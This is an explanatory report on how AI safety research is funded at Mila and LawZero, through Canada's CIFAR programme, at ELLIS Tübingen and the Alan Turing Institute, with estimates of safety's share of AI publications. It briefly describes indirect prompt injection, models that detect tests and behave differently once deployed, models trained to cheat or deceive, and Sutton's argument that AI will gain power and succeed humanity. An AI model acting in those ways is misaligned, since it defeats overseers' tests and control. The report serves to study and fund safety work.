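Mila received money specifically for AI safety well before the federal government offered any. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes a grant of US$2.4 million over four years, starting in July 2017, with US$1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal and US$800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Open Philanthropy asked the professors how much they could use productively and gave them the full amount, which for Bengio was US$400,000 a year. It thought that Mila was already fairly well funded and could not use much more, so a larger grant would probably not have produced much more safety research.

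Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about the several projects Bengio had proposed, but he could drop any of them for other safety research that looked more promising. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or companies, so students who became interested in safety there might take that interest with them.

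Open Philanthropy kept some influence over how the grant was spent because it could decline to renew it. It planned to talk to Bengio after six months and then every year, and said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It later recommended another US$2 million over two years for safety research at the institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*.

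Bengio seems to have become interested in AI safety before Mila received a grant for it. In the online forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier, and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another wrote that David Krueger, then Bengio's student, ran safety meetups at Mila and had done a lot to get Bengio interested. Krueger later received a start-up grant for his own group at Cambridge. Forum comments are weak evidence, but these suggest that a student and a conference, rather than a grant, got Bengio interested.

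### Bengio's change of direction

For several years safety was one subject among many in Bengio's laboratory. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio dates his "new scientific direction" to 2023, when he recognised how quickly private companies were approaching human-level AI. Nobody knew how to keep such systems from harming people, either on their own or because someone told them to.

ChatGPT was a major reason AI safety gained a place in Canada's national AI institutes. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that Bengio tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and was impressed by its command of language but alarmed by where the technology was heading. He became the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. The companies carried on, and in spring 2024 he began work on a safer kind of AI system.

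Bengio had held a safety grant for years before safety became his main concern, a change he attributes to the technology. The grant may have made that change easier, since he already had students and colleagues who knew the subject, but this is hard to tell without knowing what his group would have worked on without the grant.

On 28 March 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director. He said in Mila's announcement (2025) that his new work on safety took a great deal of time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the post. He stayed at Mila in a new position as founder and scientific adviser, remained on its scientific council, kept his Canada CIFAR AI Chair and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, became interim director.

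### LawZero

Bengio launched his nonprofit, LawZero, on 3 June 2025. Its stated purpose is to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives (LawZero, 2025). Desmarais reports in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer* that early donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The initial funding was nearly US$30 million, according to iask.ca's *Will AI go rogue?* (2025), a summary of news coverage.

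LawZero's main project is a system that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers usually train language models to imitate human text and then to give answers that people like. Bengio wants Scientist AI to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. It would treat what people write as evidence about the writers. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the system should take it as a fact that a person wrote this and look for an explanation, such as a mistake or a joke. It would have no goals of its own and keep no memory from one question to the next.

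Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and the estimates would have to be accurate even in situations unlike anything in the training data. Bengio also hopes to eventually build safe agents on the same foundation.

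LawZero is legally separate from Mila, but Mila incubated it and serves as its operating partner. In its 2024–25 accounts, Mila listed about C$2.55 million of spending on LawZero separately from its own spending. By July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff on the second floor of Mila's building and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, had come from Mila.

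Mila and LawZero are both nonprofits, so other differences must help explain why Bengio set up a separate organisation. LawZero has a single purpose, while Mila has 176 partner organisations, a network of 53 start-ups and some income from contracts with industry. LawZero can also hire a team to build one system, which is hard to do with professors who each have their own plans and students who need their own papers. Some commercial questions remain open, since LawZero's managers expect to start with a tool that companies could attach to their existing models.

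### How far could Bengio redirect Mila?

Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research in Montreal, became Mila's permanent director in September 2025. He told BetaKit that his priorities were to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new start-ups. He was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely.

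Two months later, in an interview published as *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* (Hemmadi, 2025), he said he wanted more researchers to combine AI with another field, such as ecology or medicine. He also saw openings for academics in training models with less energy and in building systems that learn continually, both of which are capability research. He did not list safety among his priorities in either interview, although he said he wanted to promote responsible adoption. Interviews are a rough guide to what a director will do, and both reporters were mainly interested in business and technology.

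A scientific director has limited power to change what an institute studies. At Mila, the director decides which researchers may join and encourages them to work together, but professors have their own university posts, grants and students. Larochelle spoke of wanting to "nudge" them. With more than 650 projects under way, even a persuasive director would need years to make a large difference, mostly through new appointments.

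Bengio remained director of Mila for about two years after he turned to safety. He would have had a strong reason to stay if the post had been a good way to turn the institute towards safety too, but he found that it took time away from the safety research he wanted to do. He seems to have influenced donors and politicians more than he influenced his colleagues. Mila raised nearly C$2 million in donations in a year for his work on safety and public policy, he chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and federal ministers praise LawZero.

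A count of safety papers by Mila's other professors before and after 2023 might change this account. Some of them do such work, including Gauthier Gidel, who looks for automatic ways to find weaknesses in language models. But the board did not choose a successor with the same priorities as the founder, despite the founder's fame, and the most ambitious safety project in Mila's building belongs to another organisation.

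### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, funds academic research through CIFAR. The grant is C$27 million and runs from November 2024 to March 2029, according to a Government of Canada record. Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of Vector direct the research programme.

Canada's AI safety funder defines safety broadly. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists algorithmic bias, discrimination, deepfakes, cyberattacks, unreliable answers and loss of human control among the funder's concerns. Britain's institute had publicly set bias aside the year before. Canadian researchers who study discrimination can therefore apply for safety funding, which means more competition for those who study loss of control.

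The first ten grants came in June 2025, each worth C$100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Perhaps four of the ten fit the narrow definition of AI safety. For instance, Gillian Hadfield of Vector planned to use debates between AI agents to test and improve how they reason about norms. Sheila McIlraith, also of Vector, wanted to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents. Other projects dealt with foreign disinformation, privacy in image generators and software for self-driving cars.

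Several winners could take up safety research without changing their existing work much. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who works on automated chemistry laboratories, proposed safety equipment for them, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Gidel's project borrowed methods from attacks on image classifiers. This fits the idea that small grants can bring established researchers into safety when it is close to their existing work. All ten teams already had a chairholder, so the chairs had given CIFAR a pool of people to draw on. It is unclear whether the winners would have done the same work with their chair money.

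One of the ten grants went to Bengio, the day after he launched LawZero. CIFAR's C$100,000 was far less than LawZero's reported funding, but it could pay for postdoctoral researchers on his project. The project aimed to find the hidden reasons behind a language model's answers and use them to monitor AI agents.

In February 2026 CIFAR funded four Canadian projects as its part of the Alignment Project, the British-led fund. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, gives the terms as C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year and access to computing. These projects are much closer to the narrow definition:

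- Zhijing Jin of Vector is using game theory to look for guarantees against misbehaviour when several AI agents work together.
- Linglong Kong of Amii is testing whether further training can correct a deployed model that has learned to cheat or deceive, or whether such models need more fundamental safeguards.
- Bei Jiang, also of Amii, is estimating the risk of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.
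- Yonatan Kahn, a University of Toronto professor, is generating data from simulated particle physics. Because researchers know the true values behind the data, they can check whether a model has learned them.

If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 99 per cent chance of finding no failures. A service that handles ten million requests a day would still produce about ten. To address this problem, Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

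The next grants, in March 2026, split a little over C$1 million among eight projects in the social sciences and humanities. Davidson (2026) describes them in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. One team will work with Indigenous communities on their own system for governing AI. Another will survey voters repeatedly to see whether regular conversations with a chatbot change their political views more than a single one does. A third, which includes the Amii computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, will use economic theory to work out how to certify an AI system for a particular professional role.

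Mila also has an AI Safety Studio, an applied engineering and design group that it launched in 2025 together with studios for climate and social projects. Its first project aims to reduce the risks when people in psychological distress turn to chatbots. This is safety research in the broad sense and has a good chance of helping people soon, but it has little in common with Bengio's worries about losing control of AI.

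### How the sums compare

Safety has a small share of the money. The table sets the main safety budgets beside some larger ones.

| Funding | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic talent, mainly chairs | C$162.2 million | Ten years | C$16.2 million |
| Commercialisation under the 2021 strategy | C$185 million | Five years | C$37 million |
| Mila's income from all sources | C$57.2 million | 2024–25 | C$57.2 million |
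| CIFAR's safety research programme | C$27 million | November 2024 to March 2029 | About C$6 million |
| Awards by that programme in 2025 | C$2.4 million | One year | C$2.4 million |

In 2025 CIFAR's safety programme awarded a total across Canada equal to about 4 per cent of Mila's income for 2024–25. This was slightly less than the amount Mila's accounts show for LawZero.

The comparison is rough. Chairholders such as Duvenaud do safety research with money that does not appear in any safety budget, so actual safety funding is higher. But grants that professors receive through their universities also raise the totals for other subjects.

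### The turn towards adoption

In July 2025 the three institutes and CIFAR asked the federal government for C$434 million. According to Hemmadi, they wanted C$186 million for chairs, C$108 million for commercialisation and adoption, C$75 million to invest in start-ups led by scientists, and C$65 million for administration. None of these items was specifically for safety. CIFAR's safety programme already had funding until 2029, which may partly explain the omission, but the request still suggests which arguments the institutes thought would persuade ministers.

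The government announced its new strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It includes C$2.3 billion in spending (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). Its central goal is to get people to use AI, with a target of 60 per cent of businesses having adopted AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

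Safety belongs to the first of the plan's six "pillars", and Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls security and safety "paramount". The reasoning is that people will not use technology they think is dangerous, so making AI safer will speed up its adoption. This gives safety researchers a useful argument for funding, though it suits some of them better than others. Research on certifying products or labelling AI-generated content helps adoption directly, but a conclusion that companies should not release a certain kind of system works against the plan's main target.

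The strategy promises C$50 million, about 2 per cent of the total, to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The money is for tracking risks, doing technical research and testing models, with no stated share for universities. The three national AI institutes will get C$130 million for their commercialisation programmes. *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* puts the overall funding to expand these three institutes at nearly C$350 million.

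The government also plans to increase the number of chairs to nearly 200. It gives the current number as 130, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives 143, so the increase could be about 55 to 70. The new chairs may matter more for safety research than the C$50 million. If even ten of the new holders worked on safety, each would have five years of support, much longer than any of CIFAR's safety grants.

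### Two views from Amii

Amii had 32 of the 42 chairs that CIFAR announced in May 2026, according to Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026), so it will probably have a large influence on how the chairs develop. It has recently recruited mainly people who can apply AI to other fields, such as health and energy. It also has a director of AI trust and safety, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac. When Kong and Jiang won their alignment grants, she said that the science of AI safety was "absolutely critical" and that the institute was well placed to lead in it (Amii, 2026).

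Richard Sutton, Amii's most famous researcher, had his chair renewed in the same round but sees the future very differently from Bengio. Sutton helped to develop reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital intelligence, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He reasoned that humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

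Many people who fear advanced AI would accept most of Sutton's argument, but they think succession would be a disaster. He encourages people to see it as an achievement of science and to think of the new minds as something like their offspring. The last step of his argument is also open to doubt. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a highly intelligent system that has no goals of its own and so no reason to gather power. If it works, an AI can be highly intelligent without seeking power, and people would have more choice about the outcome than Sutton allows. Sutton and Bengio both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and the federal strategy celebrates them and Geoffrey Hinton as the "three so-called godfathers of AI".

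## How did funding terms shape safety work in Tübingen and at the Alan Turing Institute?

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in southern Germany, funds its group leaders for six years and lets them choose their own topics. Three of its groups work on AI safety, and at least two of their leaders were already safety researchers when the institute hired them. Britain's Alan Turing Institute received a large core grant, but its research council attached conditions, and a minister then told it to concentrate on defence. The funding terms probably affected safety work at both institutes, but the institutes also differ in size, age, hiring and many other ways, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases how much the terms mattered.

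### Who pays in Tübingen

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers that grew out of a 2018 open letter from leading European scientists. In January 2022, it announced that its first institute would receive €100 million over ten years from the Hector Foundation, founded by Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP (ELLIS, 2022). The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million and agreed to provide the building and administration.

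The public case for the gift had little to do with safety. When the institute opened in July 2023, the state's science minister, Petra Olschowski, said the money would make the institute competitive with the research departments of major AI companies, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Top European location for artificial intelligence*.

The Max Planck Society, which runs publicly funded research institutes across Germany, supports the ELLIS Institute Tübingen less directly. On its website, the ELLIS Institute names only the Hector Foundation and the state as its funders, but most of its group leaders are also affiliated with the nearby Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director there, is also the ELLIS Institute's scientific director. Group leaders with a joint appointment also belong to the Tübingen AI Center, which the Max Planck institute runs with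 the University of Tübingen on permanent government funding. So although the ELLIS Institute calls itself privately funded, its researchers rely on public institutions for much of what they use.

### What a group leader receives

ELLIS Institute Tübingen calls its group leaders Hector Endowed Fellows. Its advertisement for posts starting in 2026, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, offers "full academic freedom" and money for staff, equipment and running costs, with no teaching and few administrative duties. The posts are open to applicants from all areas of machine learning and AI, and from related disciplines.

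The endowed posts in Tübingen initially last six years, and the foundation promised funding for ten. This makes them closer to Canada's five-year AI chairs than to most endowed posts. Group leaders may get a permanent job through a tenure-track option at the Max Planck institute, and outstanding senior candidates can become professors at the university.

The Hector-endowed fellowships in Tübingen are much more generous than the Canadian chairs. Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* describes a plan for up to 15 group leaders. If the institute filled all 15 posts and split the foundation's money evenly, each group would have up to about €670,000 a year before shared costs, compared with an average of about C$114,000 for a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

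Researchers get this freedom only after the institute has chosen them. Applicants submit up to three pages on their past work and future plans, so the people who select them know roughly what they intend to study. Not teaching gives a safety researcher more time, but it also makes undergraduates less likely to come across this young subject before they choose a supervisor.

### Three safety groups and six others

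Jonas Geiping joined in October 2023 as one of the institute's first four group leaders. His team studies whether safety and security problems in machine learning have feasible technical solutions. It also works on efficiency, which is a goal of capability research, so not all of its work counts as safety.

The other two safety groups started in autumn 2025, and their leaders had clearly chosen the subject before they came. Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* describes their careers. Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads the AI Safety and Alignment group, had worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Sahar Abdelnabi came from Microsoft, where she studied AI security. One of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, an attack that gets an AI system to obey instructions hidden in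 material it reads, such as a web page. Her group in Tübingen, COMPASS, works on AI agents that people can steer and that cooperate safely with each other.

The institute added safety research by hiring two people who already did it, and Andriushchenko at least would very likely have continued it elsewhere. Their posts determined where they did the research and gave them access to several doctoral programmes through which the institute's group leaders recruit students.

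Andriushchenko's career also shows how support from different funders can accumulate. Open Philanthropy's fellowship helped pay for his doctorate in Switzerland, which he finished in 2024. The fellowship ended with the degree, but by then the Hector Foundation was paying for jobs in Tübingen. In January 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded $1 million for his research, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*.

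In February 2026 all three leaders won money from Britain's Alignment Project for safety research in the narrow sense. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, the grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that can do this could behave well during a safety test and differently once customers use it, making the test result worthless. The team plans to develop ways to measure and reduce test awareness. It will also publish recipes for training "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that others can study it.

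The safety work came before these grants. Geiping's group had existed for more than two years when the British award arrived, and the other two for only about five months. Although applications to the Alignment Project closed in September 2025, before Abdelnabi had started, the Tübingen AI Center had announced both new groups, with their safety subjects, before either leader arrived. The grants paid for more people to do work that the leaders had already chosen. All three may have expected to find outside money for safety, which would have made it an easier subject to choose.

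The same funding terms also support much research outside safety. In November 2026 the Tübingen AI Center listed nine groups with links to the ELLIS Institute, counting Geiping's, which appears under Max Planck. Six of them do not work mainly on safety. Maximilian Dax, who arrived in the same month as Andriushchenko, uses machine learning to analyse gravitational waves, and Antonio Orvieto studies how large models behave during training. Wieland Brendel's group, also one of the six, works on robustness, so the broad definition would raise the number of safety groups to four. The number of groups also changes over time. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who came in 2023 to study algorithms in society, was not on the November list.

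The groups can use the computing resources of the Tübingen AI Center, whose 25 research groups share a university-run service called the ML Cloud. The job advertisement offers money for equipment but does not specify a number of chips. A study of test awareness requires enough computing to run and retrain existing models, far less than building a leading model from scratch.

### What the Alan Turing Institute was for

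David Cameron's government set up the Turing in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and AI was added to its remit two years later, according to BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It is a charity based in the British Library. Five universities founded it, and more than a dozen later backed it. Its core funding comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of the government funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

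In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute secured £100 million of core funding over five years. That averages £20 million a year, roughly twice what the Hector Foundation gives Tübingen. But the Turing had 104 projects at the time, so an even split would have given each less than £200,000 a year. Many also had money from elsewhere.

The Alan Turing Institute worked mainly on health, the environment and national security. Most of its safety research was about safety in the broad sense, including work on responsible AI and ethics and a report on how romance scammers use AI. It was also a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, companies and universities that deals with AI-related security threats. None of the five research missions in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) is about alignment or loss of control.

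Some of its security work falls outside AI safety because it uses AI to protect infrastructure from attackers. One team is developing a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, which imitates the control system of a power station or water plant to expose what malicious software was designed to do. Another project is closer to safety. It is developing standard tests for AI systems meant to help defend such infrastructure, since an operator would want to know how often such a system fails before letting it shut anything down.

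Critics accused the institute of falling behind in AI itself. In a report, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague recommended winding down its functions, arguing that it had not kept Britain at the cutting edge. This charge was especially awkward for a national AI institute after the rise of large language models. In spring 2025, a Turing team commissioned by the government spent six weeks adapting a small model that could run on a laptop. The model answered questions about patients' symptoms about as well as the best large models of the time. That was a good result for six weeks' work, but it was capability research, and it came more than two years after ChatGPT.

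### Conditions, closures and a minister's letter

The five-year award came with demands for reform. An independent review panel found clear value in the institute's work but called its governance a "hindrance" and judged that some programmes duplicated research elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel also thought a national institute needed core funding for several years at a time. However, Research Live (2024) reported that the panel wanted any future core funding to depend on governance changes, a clearer account of what the institute would do, an implementation plan and a five-year financial plan.

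The Turing responded by closing, completing or spinning out 78 projects. It had reviewed the projects during the financial year that ended in March 2025, and in April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of 104 would continue. The annual report attributes the cuts to a new strategy from the board, in line with the research council's conditions. So the closures resulted mainly from the terms of the core grant. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* links them to a letter from Kyle, then the technology secretary, but he sent it in July 2025, three months after Girolami's statement.

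Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that the decision to end a project did not reflect its quality. Many staff were still unhappy, and at the end of 2024, 93 of them signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. It is unclear how many of the 78 projects dealt with safety, even in the broad sense.

In his letter, Kyle said he wanted defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" at the centre of the institute's work. He also suggested changing its leadership and made further government investment conditional on delivery. According to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, he promised to maintain research funding from national security and defence for three years, but wrote that the government could review the longer-term arrangement as early as 2026. The institute had secured that arrangement only in 2024, and it was supposed to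 last five years.

The board agreed to do more defence work, and Innes announced in September 2025 that she would leave. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports that managers allegedly told a staff meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. Both directors of the institute's public policy programme had left by then. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, objected that the country needed a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethics of AI. The government replied that the Turing was independent but relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for ministers to have some input.

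A government may reasonably decide what it wants from a national institute that it largely funds. But people who study the misuse of AI or its effects on society will sometimes reach conclusions that ministers dislike, and they are in a weak position if those ministers can reopen the budget after a year.

UKRI's own review, published in April 2026 as *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, acknowledged scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended that the institute adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, make its decisions about priorities more transparent, and bring back outside scientific advice. They also wanted closer ties with the institute's main partners and an agreed way of measuring value for money. George Williamson, the incoming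 chief executive, had until September to produce a plan, and UKRI would then commission an independent assessment of it.

Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (30 November 2026) reported that academic reviewers had found "positive progress" and considered the institute on the right trajectory. That should make its funding more secure. But the reviewers were judging an institute with defence at its core, so their approval doesn't indicate that it will do more alignment research.

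### Crowcroft's comparison with Max Planck

Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, helped to plan the Turing from July 2014, before it opened. In *Ten Years of Turing*, his slides for a talk in December 2025, he complained that it had never had long-term assured funding and that money had come in "dribs and drabs" or in sums too large to manage (Crowcroft, 2025). He also said that the five-year review was two years late, that its report was badly ambiguous, and that informal pressure from government had undermined the independence of the research. He would have preferred long-term funding like that of the Max Planck institutes and INRIA, the French national institute for computer science.

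Crowcroft was defending an institute he had helped to build, and his slides give little evidence for these complaints, but events since 2024 support the main one. A minister cast doubt on the institute's five-year funding settlement after a year, so it is not much use for planning a doctoral student's project.

His comparison only partly fits the ELLIS Institute, because the permanent government money goes to the Max Planck institute and the Tübingen AI Center. The ELLIS Institute's main gift lasts ten years, and its posts start at six years. On paper, that is not enormously longer than the Turing's five years. The institutes differ more in who can change the research subject during that time.

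| | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | €100 million over ten years from a foundation, plus €25 million from the state | £100 million over five years from a research council, plus other grants and partners' money |
| Who chooses the subject | Each group leader, after selection | The board, under the research council's conditions and pressure from ministers |
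| Scale | Nine groups in November 2026 | 104 projects, cut to 22 |
| Computing | A service shared with the university and Max Planck | Little or none of its own, by Crowcroft's account |

The Turing's core grant was nominally institutional funding, but its conditions left the board with far less freedom than one would expect from such funding. A group leader in Tübingen could switch from one line of safety research to another at short notice without asking permission, whereas a project leader at the Turing in 2025 depended on the subject fitting the new strategy.

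There is also evidence that freedom to choose research topics is not enough to produce safety work. Before the cuts, the Turing supported a very wide range of projects, but alignment did not become one of its main subjects. In Tübingen, most people with the same freedom study subjects other than safety. This fits Myers and Tham's conclusion that the terms of a grant mainly affect who applies.

### Other explanations for the difference

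Timing may explain as much as the funding terms do. The Turing built up its programme after 2015, when few academics worked on alignment. The ELLIS Institute hired all its group leaders after ChatGPT came out, when a committee looking for promising young researchers was bound to meet some who worked on safety. If the Turing had started in 2023 with a dozen empty posts, it might have hired a few safety researchers too.

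The two institutes also hired differently. Tübingen recruits a researcher, provides a budget and lets the new group grow. The Turing relied heavily on fellows who kept their jobs at partner universities, and these fellows usually bring their existing subjects with them. A fellow who became interested in alignment could also pursue it at their own university, where the work would not count towards the Turing's record.

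The difference in size makes the two institutes harder to compare. Three groups make up a third of the ELLIS Institute, but three projects among the Turing's 104 would have been easy to miss. A fairer comparison would use one definition of safety to count researchers and papers at both institutes, including the Turing's fellows at their own universities.

Computing helped Tübingen, though probably less than one of Crowcroft's stories suggests. He writes that Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first large language model about a decade ago because of the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of web pages. There may be more to the story, since a few terabytes would have fitted on a handful of ordinary hard drives even then. The design behind today's language models dates only from 2017, so an earlier attempt would have produced something much weaker. But an institute without its own computers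 has to ask somebody else before it can try such projects, and Crowcroft thought the Turing should have been a laboratory with its own machines.

Governance is a more serious rival to the funding explanation. According to Crowcroft, the Turing's founders had to make competing universities cooperate without enough money to influence them, and most partners held some areas back, as Cambridge did with health. Outsiders told the 2024 panel that they saw the institute as a competitor. Better funding terms might not have solved these problems. The problems may even have made the terms stricter, since the research council imposed its conditions largely because of concerns about how the institute was run.

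Finally, Britain already had a government body for AI safety, the UK AI Security Institute. It has its own technical staff and closer contact with AI companies than the Turing does, so ministers had less reason to ask the Turing for research on loss of control. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that the autumn 2026 Budget gave the Security Institute another £120 million, more than the Turing's five-year core award.

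In July 2025, Kyle told the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence. At the end of that month, the AI Security Institute, part of Kyle's department, opened the Alignment Project to researchers from any country. Seven months later, the department was paying for five alignment researchers in Tübingen.

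## How much academic AI research is about safety?

Safety research is a small but fast-growing part of AI research. It made up a little under 3 per cent of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 on a broad definition, and 8.3 per cent of the papers accepted by two leading machine learning conferences in 2026 on a narrow one. The narrow definition gives the larger figure because the two counts cover very different sets of publications. Neither figure is precise, and a modest error in the method can make a count several times too high.

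### Ways of counting

The easiest method is a keyword search. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019, with separate queries for 11 areas such as reward hacking, fairness and explainability. They adjusted the queries until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results was relevant, which limits false hits but doesn't show how many safety papers the search missed. They found that activity rose markedly from 2015, mostly because of work on explainability, and that there was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018.

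Juric and colleagues did not estimate safety's share of AI research, and they defined safety very broadly. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" were among the most common keywords. Much of this work was probably ordinary engineering research by people who wanted their software to be easy to interpret.

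Keywords also have several meanings. "Alignment", for instance, can mean lining up two medical images. Reading each paper solves this but is slow. For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,666 papers from a database search that closed on 1 November 2023, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening and full reading, they kept 383, about one in seven. Their strict rules on motivation and generality make the review a good guide to what safety researchers study, but 383 is not an estimate of the field's size.

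Another approach is to use software that groups articles that cite one another heavily, then look for groups about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, maintains a map of such groups. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists groups on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, among others. This method can find safety papers that use unusual vocabulary, but it misses any that are in a group about something else.

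For its totals, ETO uses a trained classifier instead. Staff labelled articles by hand, and the team then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, to predict whether an article was relevant to safety. ETO kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time, used them to label a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels. The newest counts replace most of these steps with a language model that reads every title and abstract.

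### The main results

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 per cent of all AI research, and that annual output grew by 312 per cent over that period. ETO's definition of safety research covers robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, but leaves out most privacy research.

The latest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page attributes 11,829 safety articles, 21 per cent of the world total, to authors at American organisations, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI and medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share was therefore about 2.8 per cent. Both totals are inferred from rounded figures, so the apparent rise from 2 per cent may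 not be real.

Conference counts cover less but show the trend more clearly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. Pure safety papers made up 2.8 per cent of the total, or 3.4 per cent with the mixed papers. The data left out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and safety research was growing quickly that year.

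Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrow definition of safety and had a language model classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still only 1.5 per cent. It reached 4.0 per cent in 2024.

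*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online post from 2026, covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It puts safety's share of papers at 0.3 per cent in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS, which had yet to take place. The rise matches Silva's trend, but the two counts are not fully independent. Both used DeepSeek language models and nearly identical categories, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

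The language model that counted safety papers read only abstracts, so some of the rise may reflect a fashion for mentioning safety. Silva tried to remove papers that treated safety as a side note, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. A second language model made the same decision on 85 per cent of papers, but since most candidates passed, that agreement is only moderately better than chance. The rise is too large for fashion to explain all of it.

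### How a good classifier can triple the count

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers concern safety. A classifier finds 90 per cent of them, or 1,800, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000, or 4,900. It labels 6,700 papers as safety research, more than three times the true number, and nearly three quarters of those are about something else. Irrelevant papers vastly outnumber relevant ones, so even a low error rate produces many wrongly flagged papers.

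Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But if the researchers believe the false-positive rate is 4 per cent when it is actually 5, the formula gives 3.1 per cent, which is too high by more than half. To measure a 5 per cent rate to within one percentage point, they would have to check about 1,800 irrelevant papers by hand, far more than most studies check.

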